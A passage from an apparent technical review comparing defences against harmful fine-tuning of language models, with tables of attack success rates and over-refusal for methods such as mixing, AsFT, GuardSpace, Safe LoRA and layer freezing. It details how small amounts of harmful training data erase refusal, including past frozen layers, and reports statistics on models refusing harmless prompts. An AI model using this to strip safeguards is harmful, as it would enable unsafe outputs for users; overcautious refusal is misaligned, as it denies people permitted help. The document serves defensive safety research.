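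Each cell gives the harmful score and then the task score, both in percent. The harmful score is equivalent to ASR: it is the share of answers to unseen malicious prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe. In the news task, AG News, the model sorts articles into four topics.

| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Maths | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 48.0 / 94.5 | 17.6 / 84.3 | 56.0 / 23.8 | 20.4 / 49.8 |
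| Mixing (SafeInstr) | 9.2 / 93.4 | 16.8 / 84.3 | 17.6 / 19.3 | 10.8 / 42.7 |
| Safe LoRA | 11.2 / 89.2 | 5.6 / 81.2 | 36.0 / 23.6 | 5.2 / 54.7 |
| AsFT | 6.0 / 93.3 | 4.0 / 84.3 | 14.4 / 26.0 | 3.2 / 58.9 |
| GuardSpace | 1.2 / 95.6 | 2.4 / 85.6 | 3.6 / 28.0 | – |

AsFT was safer than mixing on every task, and GuardSpace was safer still on the three tasks where it was tested. Compared with plain LoRA, mixing also lowered maths accuracy by 4.5 points, while AsFT and GuardSpace both raised it slightly.

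However, GuardSpace's figures for mixing match AsFT's exactly on all three shared tasks, so Zhang and colleagues evidently reused them instead of testing mixing separately.

The number of safety examples is also unclear. Yang and colleagues set it to 10% of "the harmful data in the Harmful Dataset". This could mean about 495 examples, if it refers to the full collection of about 4,950 from which they drew their harmful data, or 10, if it refers only to the 100 harmful examples used in training. Zhang and colleagues describe the number as 10% of the harmful portion of the training data. That is 10 examples in the main experiment, 5 when the harmful fraction is 5%, and 20 when it is 20%, all far fewer than a few hundred.

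The results don't show whether the number of safety examples scaled with the number of harmful ones. If it did, a run on clean data would contain no safety examples and would be the same as plain LoRA. Yet on clean maths data, mixing had a harmful score of 5.2% and solved 20.5% of the problems, while plain LoRA had a harmful score of 8.8% and solved 24.6%. Added safety examples could explain the difference, but so could ordinary variation between runs.

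Given the main result, however, it seems more likely that Yang and colleagues used ten safety examples than 495. With 495, they would have had five safety examples for every harmful one, and it would be surprising for mixing to do as badly as an ASR of 17.6%. Alssum and colleagues got 5.8% on maths with only one safety example for every two harmful ones.

If the baseline used only 10 safety examples, these results are weak evidence of how AsFT compares with mixing as it is usually done. In Qi and colleagues' test with 100 harmful examples, adding 10 safety examples prevented less than a third as much damage as adding 100. AsFT's lead over a baseline with 10 safety examples could shrink or disappear against one with 100 or 250.

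### How the gap varies

The largest gap between AsFT and mixing, 12.8 points, was for Llama-2 on news topics. On the same task, Yang and colleagues found much smaller gaps with three newer models:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 73.6 / 90.3 | 49.2 / 90.3 | 32.0 / 88.3 |
| Mixing (SafeInstr) | 18.8 / 89.0 | 7.2 / 83.3 | 7.6 / 84.7 |
| AsFT | 15.2 / 92.3 | 5.2 / 87.9 | 6.0 / 86.6 |

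The harmful scores mostly differ by multiples of 0.4, which suggests about 250 test prompts. If so, the gap is about five answers for Qwen-2 and about four for Gemma-2. AsFT's advantage in task accuracy is more noticeable, at 1.9 to 4.6 points.

Mixing did better in one of the GuardSpace comparisons. On maths with Gemma-2, mixing and GuardSpace both had a harmful score of 2.8%, but the model solved 76.2% of the problems with mixing and 70.2% with GuardSpace. AsFT was slightly worse than mixing on both measures, with a harmful score of 4.8% and 74.2% of the problems solved.

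The harmful scores also depend on the source of the harmful examples. For Llama-2 on news topics, mixing scored 21.6% and AsFT scored 14.4% when the harmful data came from BeaverTails. With AdvBench, the scores were 4.4% for mixing and 1.6% for AsFT, and with HarmBench, both scored 2.4%.

The case for protection is stronger at higher harmful fractions. The next table gives results for Llama-2 on maths.

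| Method | None harmful | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 8.8 / 24.6 | 40.8 / 27.2 | 56.0 / 23.8 | 34.0 / 22.4 | 60.0 / 24.6 |
| Mixing (SafeInstr) | 5.2 / 20.5 | 13.2 / 22.4 | 17.6 / 19.3 | 37.2 / 22.1 | 43.6 / 20.5 |
| Safe LoRA | 8.8 / 24.6 | 22.8 / 22.6 | 36.0 / 23.6 | 33.2 / 24.2 | 40.8 / 24.0 |
| AsFT | 2.4 / 23.2 | 7.2 / 24.2 | 14.4 / 26.0 | 15.8 / 23.2 | 20.8 / 24.8 |
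| GuardSpace | 2.8 / 26.0 | 1.2 / 28.6 | 3.6 / 28.0 | 2.8 / 22.4 | 2.4 / 24.4 |

With no harmful data, the methods differ by only a few points, and on news topics mixing and AsFT tied at 1.6%. As the harmful fraction rises, mixing gets much worse, AsFT gets somewhat worse, and GuardSpace barely changes. Individual scores are not very reliable, though. Plain LoRA's harmful score fell from 56.0% to 34.0% when the harmful fraction rose from 10% to 15%, and the only likely reason is variation between runs. GuardSpace's lead at 15% and 20% is too large and consistent to attribute to such variation.

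### GuardSpace: blocking changes on harmful inputs

GuardSpace tries to make the LoRA update have no effect when the prompt is harmful. Zhang and colleagues prepare each adapted layer as follows:

1. Run a few hundred harmful prompts through the aligned model and record the vectors that enter the layer, as the columns of a matrix $X$.
2. Compute $C = XX^\top$ and find its eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. These are the input directions that none of the harmful prompts uses.
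3. Build the projection $P$ onto those directions, so that $PX = 0$.
4. Train the LoRA matrices $B$ and $A$ with $P$ held fixed, so that the layer computes
$$h = W'x + BAPx.$$

$W'$ is the original weight matrix with a correction that leaves the model unchanged at the start of training. For any recorded harmful input, $BAPx$ is zero whatever $B$ and $A$ learn. Suppose the only harmful input is $(1, 0)$. Then

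$$P = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad BA = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&2\end{pmatrix},\quad BAP = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The update no longer changes the layer's output for $(1, 0)$, but it can still change the output for $(0, 1)$, which a maths problem might use. A new harmful prompt at $(0.9, 0.4)$ is only partly protected, because the update changes its output by $(0, 0.8)$.

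GuardSpace is stricter than SaLoRA, which protects only 32 directions of a layer's output. GuardSpace blocks any change to that output, but only for inputs like the ones it recorded. When Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce SaLoRA, it did worse than every other baseline in their setup, so they left it out of their tables. SaLoRA had also done poorly in Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' test with partly harmful data.

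GuardSpace has a second component, which initialises $B$ and $A$ from the parts of the original weights that matter least on harmful prompts. It contributes little to safety. When the maths training data was 10% harmful, the harmful score was 3.6% with both components, 5.2% without this initialisation and 52.0% without the projection.

The guarantee is probably less exact than the algebra suggests. $C$ has zero eigenvalues only if the harmful prompts produce fewer independent vectors than the layer's input has dimensions. Most layers of Llama-2-7B take inputs with 4,096 dimensions, and 520 prompts of 10 tokens each would already produce 5,200 vectors. In practice the method must treat some small eigenvalues as zero, so the update can still slightly affect harmful inputs.

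GuardSpace also needs safety data. Its harmful score was 24.8% with 120 harmful prompts and between 4% and 6% with more than 220. The prompts don't need refusals, but the aligned model could write those in minutes. The obvious comparison is therefore with adding the same 220 prompts and their refusals to the fine-tuning data. The mixing baseline probably had only 10 examples.

### When 500 safe examples failed

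Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report the worst published result for mixing in safety examples in an appendix to *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 4,500 news articles and 500 harmful examples from AdvBench, and added 500 safe examples from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF-QA. That is one safe example for every harmful one, so a very small number of safety examples can't explain the result.

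The next table gives task accuracy, then the ASR on harmful requests from StrongREJECT (SR), JailbreakBench (JB) and HarmBench (HB). Llama Guard 3 judged all the answers.

| Method | Accuracy | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 75.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| Mixing, 500 safe examples | 90.8 | 15.7 | 46.0 | 84.5 |
| Lisa | 79.4 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
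| SafeGrad | 87.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| PACT | 87.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

PACT, Wang and colleagues' own method, compares the aligned model with the base model to find about 50 tokens, such as "I" and "cannot", that the aligned model favours when it answers harmful requests. During fine-tuning, it penalises the model when its probabilities for those tokens move away from the aligned model's. Training with PACT took 1.6 times as long as plain fine-tuning and used 1.8 times as much memory.

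PACT constrains the model's outputs rather than its weights, so its advantage over mixing in safety examples is not evidence for protecting weights. The weight-protection methods tested in the same paper were unreliable. When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on maths with 10% harmful data, its HarmBench attack success rate (ASR) was 95.0% with AsFT, compared with 87.0% after plain fine-tuning. Safe LoRA held the ASR to 9.0%, but the model then solved slightly fewer maths problems than before fine-tuning, so it may have kept almost nothing it had learned from the maths data. On news topics with Qwen2.5-7B, the ASR was 95.0% with Safe LoRA and 70.5% with AsFT.

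AsFT's 70.5% in Wang and colleagues' Qwen run is far higher than the 5.2% that Yang and colleagues reported for Qwen-2-7B on the same task at the same harmful fraction. The two runs used Qwen models a generation apart. Wang and colleagues' run also had more training, with 500 harmful examples and about 7,500 weight updates, compared with 100 harmful examples and about 1,250 updates in Yang and colleagues' run. A penalty strong enough for the shorter run may be too weak for the longer one.

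SafeGrad, which edits the gradients much as A-GEM does, provides better evidence for protecting the weights. It kept the attack success rate on HarmBench at its original level while the model learned most of the task, but it needs safety data throughout training. Guo, Wu and Yiu had found SafeGrad only slightly safer than mixing in safety examples, so its large lead here is probably due to an unusually weak mixing baseline.

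### One test passed, another failed

Mixing failed to different degrees on the three tests. The paper has no plain fine-tuning run for this exact setup, but the closest one, which also included some persuasive jailbreak prompts, had an ASR of 96.8% on StrongREJECT and 95.5% on HarmBench. The 500 safe examples seem to have prevented most of the damage on StrongREJECT but very little on HarmBench.

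The 46.0% ASR on JailbreakBench is probably close to total failure. No ASR in that column exceeds 57.5%, even for models that answer 95% of HarmBench requests. JailbreakBench contains as many harmless requests as harmful ones, so an average over both would reach at most about 50%.

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to repair a model after fine-tuning in *LSSF*. They train a copy of the aligned model on 500 harmful examples until it becomes unsafe, then subtract its weights from the aligned model's to get a "safety vector". To restore refusal without disturbing what the user's fine-tuned model has learned, they add to it only the part of the vector that lies along the main directions of the aligned model's activations on 128 harmful requests and refusals. This method is closer to Safe LoRA than to methods that restrict training, because it corrects the weights afterwards.

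Their mixing baseline is VLGuard. Unlike the tables above, this one shows how often the model refused harmful requests after fine-tuning on news topics, so higher is safer.

| Model and method | Accuracy | AdvBench | HarmfulQA | CatQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain | 91% | 9% | 50% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mixing | 92% | 78% | 54% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Lisa | 90% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LSSF | 92% | 100% | 98% | 93% |
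| Llama-3.1-8B, plain | 86% | 4% | 49% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mixing | 85% | 92% | 56% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Lisa | 80% | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LSSF | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mixing in safety examples restored most refusals on AdvBench but almost none on the other two tests. The same happened on a second task, sorting Yahoo Answers questions by topic, where Qwen with mixing refused 96% of AdvBench requests but only 21% of CatQA's. AdvBench consists of instructions, while the other two tests consist of questions, so the safety examples may have taught the model to refuse harmful instructions but not harmful questions. Bianchi and colleagues similarly found that safety examples written as questions gave less protection against instructions.

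These results can't be compared exactly with the others because the tables omit the fraction of harmful training examples and the number of safety examples that VLGuard added. The training data probably included harmful examples, since plain fine-tuning left Qwen2.5-7B refusing only 9% of AdvBench requests, whereas Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean news data raised the same model's HarmBench ASR only from 7% to 8%.

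Lisa, which combines safety examples with a limit on weight movement, matched LSSF on Qwen, so safety data is not in itself the problem. On Llama, Lisa lost more accuracy than LSSF, especially on Yahoo Answers, where it scored 45% and LSSF scored 64%.

### Why mixing worked in one study and failed in another

Alssum et al. and Wang et al. both tested ordinary mixing with 10% harmful examples in the training data. The attack success rate was between 5.8% and 7.2% in one study and reached 84.5% in the other.

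| | Alssum and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ASR with mixing | 5.8% to 7.2%, each an average over three tests | 15.7%, 46.0% and 84.5% on three tests |
| Safety examples | Probably detailed refusals from WildJailbreak | Safe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF-QA |
| Safety examples per harmful example | About 0.5 | 1 |
| Harmful examples | BeaverTails | AdvBench |
| Starting model | Llama-2-7B base, given new safety training on WildJailbreak | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
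| Training | LoRA, 3 epochs | LoRA, 3 epochs |
| Judge | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 3 |

Both studies used the same number of epochs and the same judge, so neither explains the gap. A different judge would not have closed it, since no result moved by more than about 12 points when Wang and colleagues rescored several other methods with a second classifier. The ratio of safety examples to harmful ones doesn't explain the gap either, because adding safety examples failed in the study with the higher ratio.

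The content of the safety examples is the most likely cause. Wang and colleagues call their examples safe but don't say whether they are refusals. A question-and-answer dataset with safety labels can include harmless answers to ordinary questions or cautious answers to risky ones, and neither teaches the model to refuse. Pham and colleagues found that refusals of harmful requests reduced harm more than other types of safe examples.

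There is also a close precedent in BeaverTails, an earlier dataset from the same research group as PKU-SafeRLHF. When Fang, Zhou and Chen mixed it into harmless fine-tuning data, most models became less safe, so the safety examples must have caused the decline.

The starting model could explain some of the remaining difference. Alssum and colleagues' safety examples probably repeated what their model had already learned. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to refuse from Meta's own data, which may be quite different from PKU-SafeRLHF-QA. But Llama-3 had a harmful score of only 18.8% in Yang and colleagues' tests of mixing in safety examples, so mixing doesn't seem to fail on newer Llama models in general.

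Learning rate may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues used $3 \times 10^{-5}$ with a batch size of 2, and Yang and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-5}$ with a batch size of 8. Yang and colleagues report that mixing worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates, while AsFT worked across a wider one. If that is right, a single run with an untuned learning rate can make mixing look much worse than it is. A developer who didn't tune the learning rate would have the same problem, so this sensitivity is a drawback of mixing as well as a weakness in the comparison.

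Testing these explanations would take little compute. Repeating Wang and colleagues' run with 500 clear refusals, and changing nothing else, would show how much of the 84.5% came from the choice of examples.

### Can training get around protected weights?

One argument for protecting the weights is that no amount of harmful data can change a frozen layer, but early evidence suggested that this might not be enough. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) traced refusal to about 3% of a model's weights. Removing those weights destroyed refusal and left general ability mostly intact. Even with changes to those weights restricted during fine-tuning, a small amount of training could still make the model unsafe.

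Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ran a much broader test in which they froze whole layers. They found the depth at which the original model's internal state was enough to restore refusal in a damaged copy, then froze every layer up to that depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, they froze 18 of 32 layers. With these layers frozen, they fine-tuned six aligned models on 100 harmful examples, using three random seeds for each model.

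The table shows the lowest and highest results across seeds. Refusal is the share of AdvBench requests that the model explicitly refused in fluent text, and the unsafe rate is the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 flagged.

| Model | Refusal before training | Refusal after, layers frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92–0.96 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.89–0.92 |
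| Tulu-3-8B | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.53–0.74 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.84–0.94 | 0.49–0.72 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.23–0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.97–0.99 | 0.00 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.91–0.93 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.70–0.86 |

Refusal fell almost to zero in every model, even though at least half of each model's layers were frozen. The damage appeared in the layers above the frozen ones. Freezing did make the answers less harmful, particularly for OLMo-2-13B, where the share of answers that Llama Guard rated safe despite containing no refusal rose from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of those answers included a legal or ethical warning. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the model had almost no such effect, so the chosen layers do have something to do with safety.

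The result was the same for the exact layers that Li, Yao and colleagues had proposed for SPPFT. Lee and colleagues froze these layers in four models and trained the rest on 100 harmful examples. Refusal ended between 0.00 and 0.19, and freezing the proposed layers did not clearly work better than freezing an equal number of other layers in any of the models. Li, Yao and colleagues had seen SPPFT weaken as they added harmful examples, and Lee and colleagues trained only on harmful examples.

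Freezing works better when the training data contains only a few harmful examples. When 5% of the data was harmful and the rest was task data, Llama-3.1-8B with frozen layers kept a refusal rate between 0.74 and 0.92 and still learned its task. At 15%, the refusal rate fell to between 0.08 and 0.14. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing can protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a little harmful material, but does not protect against someone who chooses how much to include.

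The 5% result may not carry over to larger datasets, because the mix had only 100 examples, five of them harmful. With purely harmful data, freezing still protected Llama with 10 examples but had failed by 25. A dataset of 5,000 examples that is 5% harmful would contain 250 harmful ones, and freezing might fail there if their number matters more than their share. Harmless data seems to dilute the effect of harmful examples, since SPPFT protected Llama-2 fairly well with 50 harmful examples among about 1,000 harmless ones. A company would need to test freezing at the size of its customers' datasets before relying on it.

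Protecting directions instead of whole layers might avoid the problem if some directions controlled only safety. LSSF is based on this idea, and Zhou and colleagues describe the safety subspace as stable during fine-tuning and separate from general ability. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence of such a subspace in either weights or activations. The directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened unsafe behaviour, and harmful and harmless prompts activated overlapping parts of the model.

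Their finding doesn't contradict LSSF's test results, because a correction can restore refusal even if it also affects more than safety. But it makes it less likely that a method can block all harmful learning along certain directions without hurting task performance. GuardSpace comes closest to doing so. It restricts the update in every layer it adapts, so the damage can't move to an unprotected adapted layer, and it remained effective with 200 harmful examples in 1,000. However, its protection depends on new harmful prompts resembling the recorded ones, and only its own developers have reported results for it.

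Lee and colleagues did not test whether adding safety examples would keep a model safe under the same conditions. The nearest comparison is Qi and colleagues' experiment with 100 harmful examples, where GPT-3.5 Turbo was far less safe after fine-tuning than before, even with an equal number of safety examples added.

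## The cost in refused harmless requests

Safety measures often make a model also refuse more harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues saw this in the first experiment with safety examples, and Alssum and colleagues saw it with DER and Lisa. But a high over-refusal rate may arise because the safety examples made the model more cautious, or because they kept an already overcautious model from changing. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado come closest to distinguishing these causes in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*.

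### Training on refusals versus matching logits

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on three tasks in turn: writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. They trained on 5,000 examples per task for three epochs. In the replay runs, they shuffled the same 500 WildJailbreak examples into every task: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. They kept only requests that the original model already handled correctly.

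The training loss was the task loss plus cross-entropy on the 500 stored answers, DER's logit-matching term, both, or neither. Adding neither is plain fine-tuning. Adding only cross-entropy is mixing, here called experience replay (ER), adding only logit matching is DER, and adding both is DER++.

The ASR is measured on 240 HarmBench requests. Over-refusal is measured on the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest and on 500 prompts from OR-Bench-hard, a much harder set. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rewrite harmful requests into safe ones that still look dangerous. OR-Bench-hard contains about 1,000 of these that at least three leading models refused, so refusal rates on it are much higher than a developer should expect in ordinary use.

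The table gives percentages after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. Lower is better in every column.

| Training | Mistral ASR | Mistral XSTest | Mistral OR-Bench-hard | Llama ASR | Llama XSTest | Llama OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Mixing (ER) | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
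| Logit matching (DER) | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Both (DER++) | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

Plain fine-tuning reduced refusals of both harmless and harmful requests. Llama's refusal rate on the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-hard fell from 72.4% to 11.1%, which would look like a great improvement to a developer who didn't also check harmful requests.

Mixing in safety examples cut the attack success rate to about 1% on both models, a large drop for Mistral, which had answered more than half of the harmful requests before fine-tuning. But refusals of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts rose from 12 to about 70 for Mistral and 62 for Llama.

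Logit matching left both models close to where they started. That is good for Llama, whose ASR and XSTest rate were both just under 5%, but bad for Mistral, which still answered 46.7% of harmful requests.

Using both losses worked best for Llama if the aim is a very low ASR. It kept the ASR at 1.4% and reduced XSTest over-refusal to 10.5%, compared with 24.9% for mixing alone. On Mistral, using both was somewhat less safe, and over-refusal was still high.

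None of this is visible in the task scores. Mistral's code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with all four kinds of training, compared with 9.8 before fine-tuning. A developer who measured only task performance and ASR would choose mixing, then learn from users about the extra refusals.

Another experiment also found over-refusal after mixing. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that training on harmful requests paired with refusals made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B resist more than 90% of harmful prompts but also refuse more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic.

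### Checks on these results

The replay runs made more weight updates than plain fine-tuning (1,032 per task compared with 936) and batched the examples differently. To test whether these differences mattered, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained a control on the same batches with both replay losses set to zero. Its attack success rate was 71.2% for Mistral and 41.7% for Llama, slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, and its over-refusal rates were within 2.9 points of plain fine-tuning's. The extra updates therefore don't explain replay's effects.

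The results were also consistent across random seeds. In three runs of one task order, mixing gave an average ASR of 1.1% and an XSTest rate of 27.5% for Mistral, and 1.5% and 26.5% for Llama. The standard deviations were two points or less, far smaller than the gap between mixing and logit matching.

With plain fine-tuning, Llama's final ASR ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% over the six possible task orders, and it was highest when science questions came last. Training on science questions first raised the ASR only to 10.4%, so the damage from a task seems to depend on what the model learned before it. With DER++, Llama's ASR stayed between 0.8% and 2.1% in every order.

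A smaller test on Gemma-2-9B, with one task order and one seed, showed the same contrast. Mixing in safety examples raised over-refusal on XSTest from 16.0% to 26.8%, while logit matching raised it only to 17.2%. Gemma's attack success rate was only 2.1% before fine-tuning, so there was little for either method to improve.

The high starting rates on OR-Bench-hard also look right. Cui and colleagues measured 69.3% for Llama-3-8B and 80.0% for Gemma-2-9B, close to the 72.4% and 79.0% here. They measured only 31.0% for the newer Llama-3.1-8B, so preserving a model's behaviour may preserve much less over-refusal in a later version of the same model.

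### Why mixing caused so many refusals

The safety examples probably had more influence in this experiment than they would in ordinary mixing. If every example counted equally, 500 safety examples and 5,000 task examples would give the safety loss a weight of $\lambda = 0.1$. Here, the training program averaged the two losses separately within each batch and then added them at equal weight. About 78% of random batches of 16 would contain at least one safety example, which makes the effective weight nearly 0.8. If the program processed four examples at a time, as it did for Gemma, the weight would be about 0.3. Ordinary mixing of the same examples might therefore cause fewer refusals but also reduce the ASR less.

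The choice of harmless examples is another likely cause. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the WildJailbreak dataset, describes four kinds of request: direct harmful requests, direct harmless ones that look dangerous, and elaborate jailbreak-style versions of each. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used direct harmful requests and jailbreak-style harmless ones. A model could fit all 500 examples without judging harm, by refusing short, direct requests and answering long, elaborate ones. XSTest prompts are short and direct, so a model that learned this rule would refuse even the harmless ones.

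*WildTeaming at Scale* shows that including harmless requests in the safety data can limit over-refusal. The paper compares Llama-2-7B base models trained on 300,000 general instructions, with or without 200,000 WildJailbreak examples. These examples were divided equally among four kinds: harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and jailbreak-style form. Adding them lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench from 59.1% to 3.1%, while over-refusal on XSTest rose only from 8.4% to 8.8%. When the safety data contained only the harmful kinds, the model refused 54.4% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts, compared with 1.6% when it contained all four.

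However, leaving out the harmless examples raised XSTest over-refusal only to 10.0% in that experiment, compared with 24.9% and 28.0% in the sequential study after mixing. The general instructions may have helped, since they gave the model many ordinary requests to answer. The sequential study's code, German news and science questions contain few such requests. A model that a hospital fine-tunes on medical records might also refuse many harmless requests, because refusals would be a large share of the ordinary conversation in its training data.

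Changing the proportions of the replay set helped somewhat. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the DER++ runs on Mistral, in two task orders, with 250 harmful and 250 harmless examples:

| Replay set | Task order | ASR | XSTest | OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 harmful, 150 harmless | Science, news, code | 8.3% | 17.6% | 58.8% |
| 250 harmful, 250 harmless | Science, news, code | 13.8% | 16.0% | 48.0% |
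| 350 harmful, 150 harmless | News, code, science | 6.7% | 17.6% | 64.6% |
| 250 harmful, 250 harmless | News, code, science | 7.9% | 16.8% | 50.0% |

Over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard fell by 11 to 15 points, but the attack success rate rose slightly. Results on XSTest changed by only two to four prompts. So adding more harmless examples of the same kind is a partial remedy at best. Nobody has run this experiment with direct harmless requests in the replay set.

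Other evidence suggests that the kind of harmless example matters more than the number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compared about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless examples that matched cues in the harmful training requests. The matched set led to much less over-refusal. A developer could therefore write a harmless counterpart for each harmful request in the safety data.

The wording of refusals in the safety examples also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divided safety answers into the refusal statement ("I can't help with that") and the reasons for it. Stock refusal statements made models more likely to react to superficial features of a request. Training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals, rarely weakened safety, and required only editing the answers.

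### Safe LoRA and over-refusal

Hsu and colleagues tested Safe LoRA for harm and task performance but not over-refusal, so their results can't show whether parameter protection causes fewer needless refusals. It might seem likely to, because it doesn't train the model to refuse anything. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied Safe LoRA to their plain fine-tuning runs, with the threshold $\tau$ at 0.5 for both models.

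On Llama, Safe LoRA lowered the average attack success rate from 38.3% to 20.3%, but over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. On Mistral, the attack success rate with Safe LoRA was 72.4%, slightly higher than the 69.6% after plain fine-tuning.

The rise of 32.6 points on Llama partly restored the original model's over-refusal. The original model had refused 72.4% of the same prompts. Plain fine-tuning lowered that rate by 61.3 points, and Safe LoRA reversed 53% of the drop. It also reversed 55% of the rise in ASR. Safe LoRA therefore moved Llama a little more than halfway back to its original behaviour on both measures, as one would expect from a method that removes part of the fine-tuning update. We can't tell from the rates alone whether the model went back to refusing the same prompts.

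Mistral's result depended on the threshold. The next table shows a separate set of runs with one task order and one seed.

| Setting | Harmful answers out of 240 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 125 | 52.1% |
| $\tau = 0.1$ | 186 | 77.5% |
| $\tau = 0.3$ | 175 | 72.9% |
| $\tau = 0.5$ | 186 | 77.5% |
| $\tau = 1.0$ | 121 | 50.4% |

Settings up to 0.5 had no useful effect. At 1.0, the method replaces the update in every layer it covers, and the ASR returned almost exactly to its starting value. The projection may have removed the harmful part of the update, or it may have removed nearly everything the model had learned. Task scores would distinguish the two, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't measure them after projection. The same doubt applies to Hsu and colleagues' test on purely harmful data, where they also projected every layer.

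Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not tune the threshold for each model, and they present the test as a sensitivity check, not a tuned comparison with replay. Their procedure may also have put Safe LoRA at a disadvantage. They trained the model on all three tasks before correcting any of the updates, so the second and third updates were trained on top of weights that the projection later changed. A developer would more naturally correct the model after each task and train the next task from the corrected model.

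It is still unclear which approach causes more over-refusal at the same level of safety. Llama refused fewer OR-Bench-hard prompts after Safe LoRA than after mixing (43.7% against 77.2%), but it also answered more harmful requests (20.3% against 1.2%). A fair comparison would adjust both methods to the same attack success rate and then compare over-refusal.

### Preserving safety and improving it

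A method preserves safety if the model refuses harmful and harmless requests about as often after fine-tuning as it did before. It improves safety if the model answers fewer harmful requests than before, ideally without refusing more harmless ones. Most papers report a single attack success rate (ASR) and don't state which was the goal.

Logit matching aims to preserve the model's behaviour, as does most parameter protection. Freezing, EWC's penalty and Safe LoRA's projection all use the aligned model's weights as a reference, and none of them trains the model to refuse requests it used to answer. A developer can't count on such methods to make a model safer than it was, although SaLoRA did leave Mistral with fewer harmful responses than it gave before fine-tuning.

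Mixing has no such limit, because its training answers can be better than the ones the model would have given. In a study by Fang and colleagues, Llama-3 gave harmful answers to 10.5% of the WildJailbreak test requests before fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning on maths raised the rate to 22.9%, but it fell below 1% when they mixed in the model's own safety examples with the unsafe answers corrected. They didn't report over-refusal, so it is unknown whether the model also refused more harmless requests, as in the sequential study.

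Which aim makes sense depends on the starting model. On Llama, mixing prevented about 9 more harmful answers out of 240 than logit matching did, but caused about 51 more refusals of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. That is probably a bad trade-off for a hospital or a tutoring company. On Mistral, mixing prevented about 110 more harmful answers and caused about 50 more XSTest refusals, which many developers would accept.

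The choice of baseline matters just as much when judging over-refusal. Alssum and colleagues compared DER with plain fine-tuning, so part of the increase they found may have been caution the original model already had. A developer who wants to preserve the original model's behavior should compare the fine-tuned model with the original. One who finds the original too cautious should count restored over-refusal as a drawback, even if the method worked as designed.

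Measurements inside the models support the same distinction. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how far fine-tuning turned each model's "refusal direction" away from the original. This direction is the difference, at one middle layer, between the model's average internal state on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, and other researchers have linked it to refusal. In Mistral, the cosine similarity with the original was 0.737 after plain fine-tuning and 0.718 after mixing, yet the attack success rates (ASRs) were 69.6% and 1.0%. With logit matching, the cosine similarity was 0.976 and the ASR was 46.7%.

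In Llama, removing the direction from the model's internal state eliminated 71% of refusals after logit matching but only 6% after mixing. Mixing may have taught the model to refuse in a different way, or the refusal may depend on a direction that can't be identified from a single layer. Either way, a protection method that keeps this direction intact preserves something about the original model, but the developer still has to test how the model answers.

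## Whether the comparisons are on equal terms

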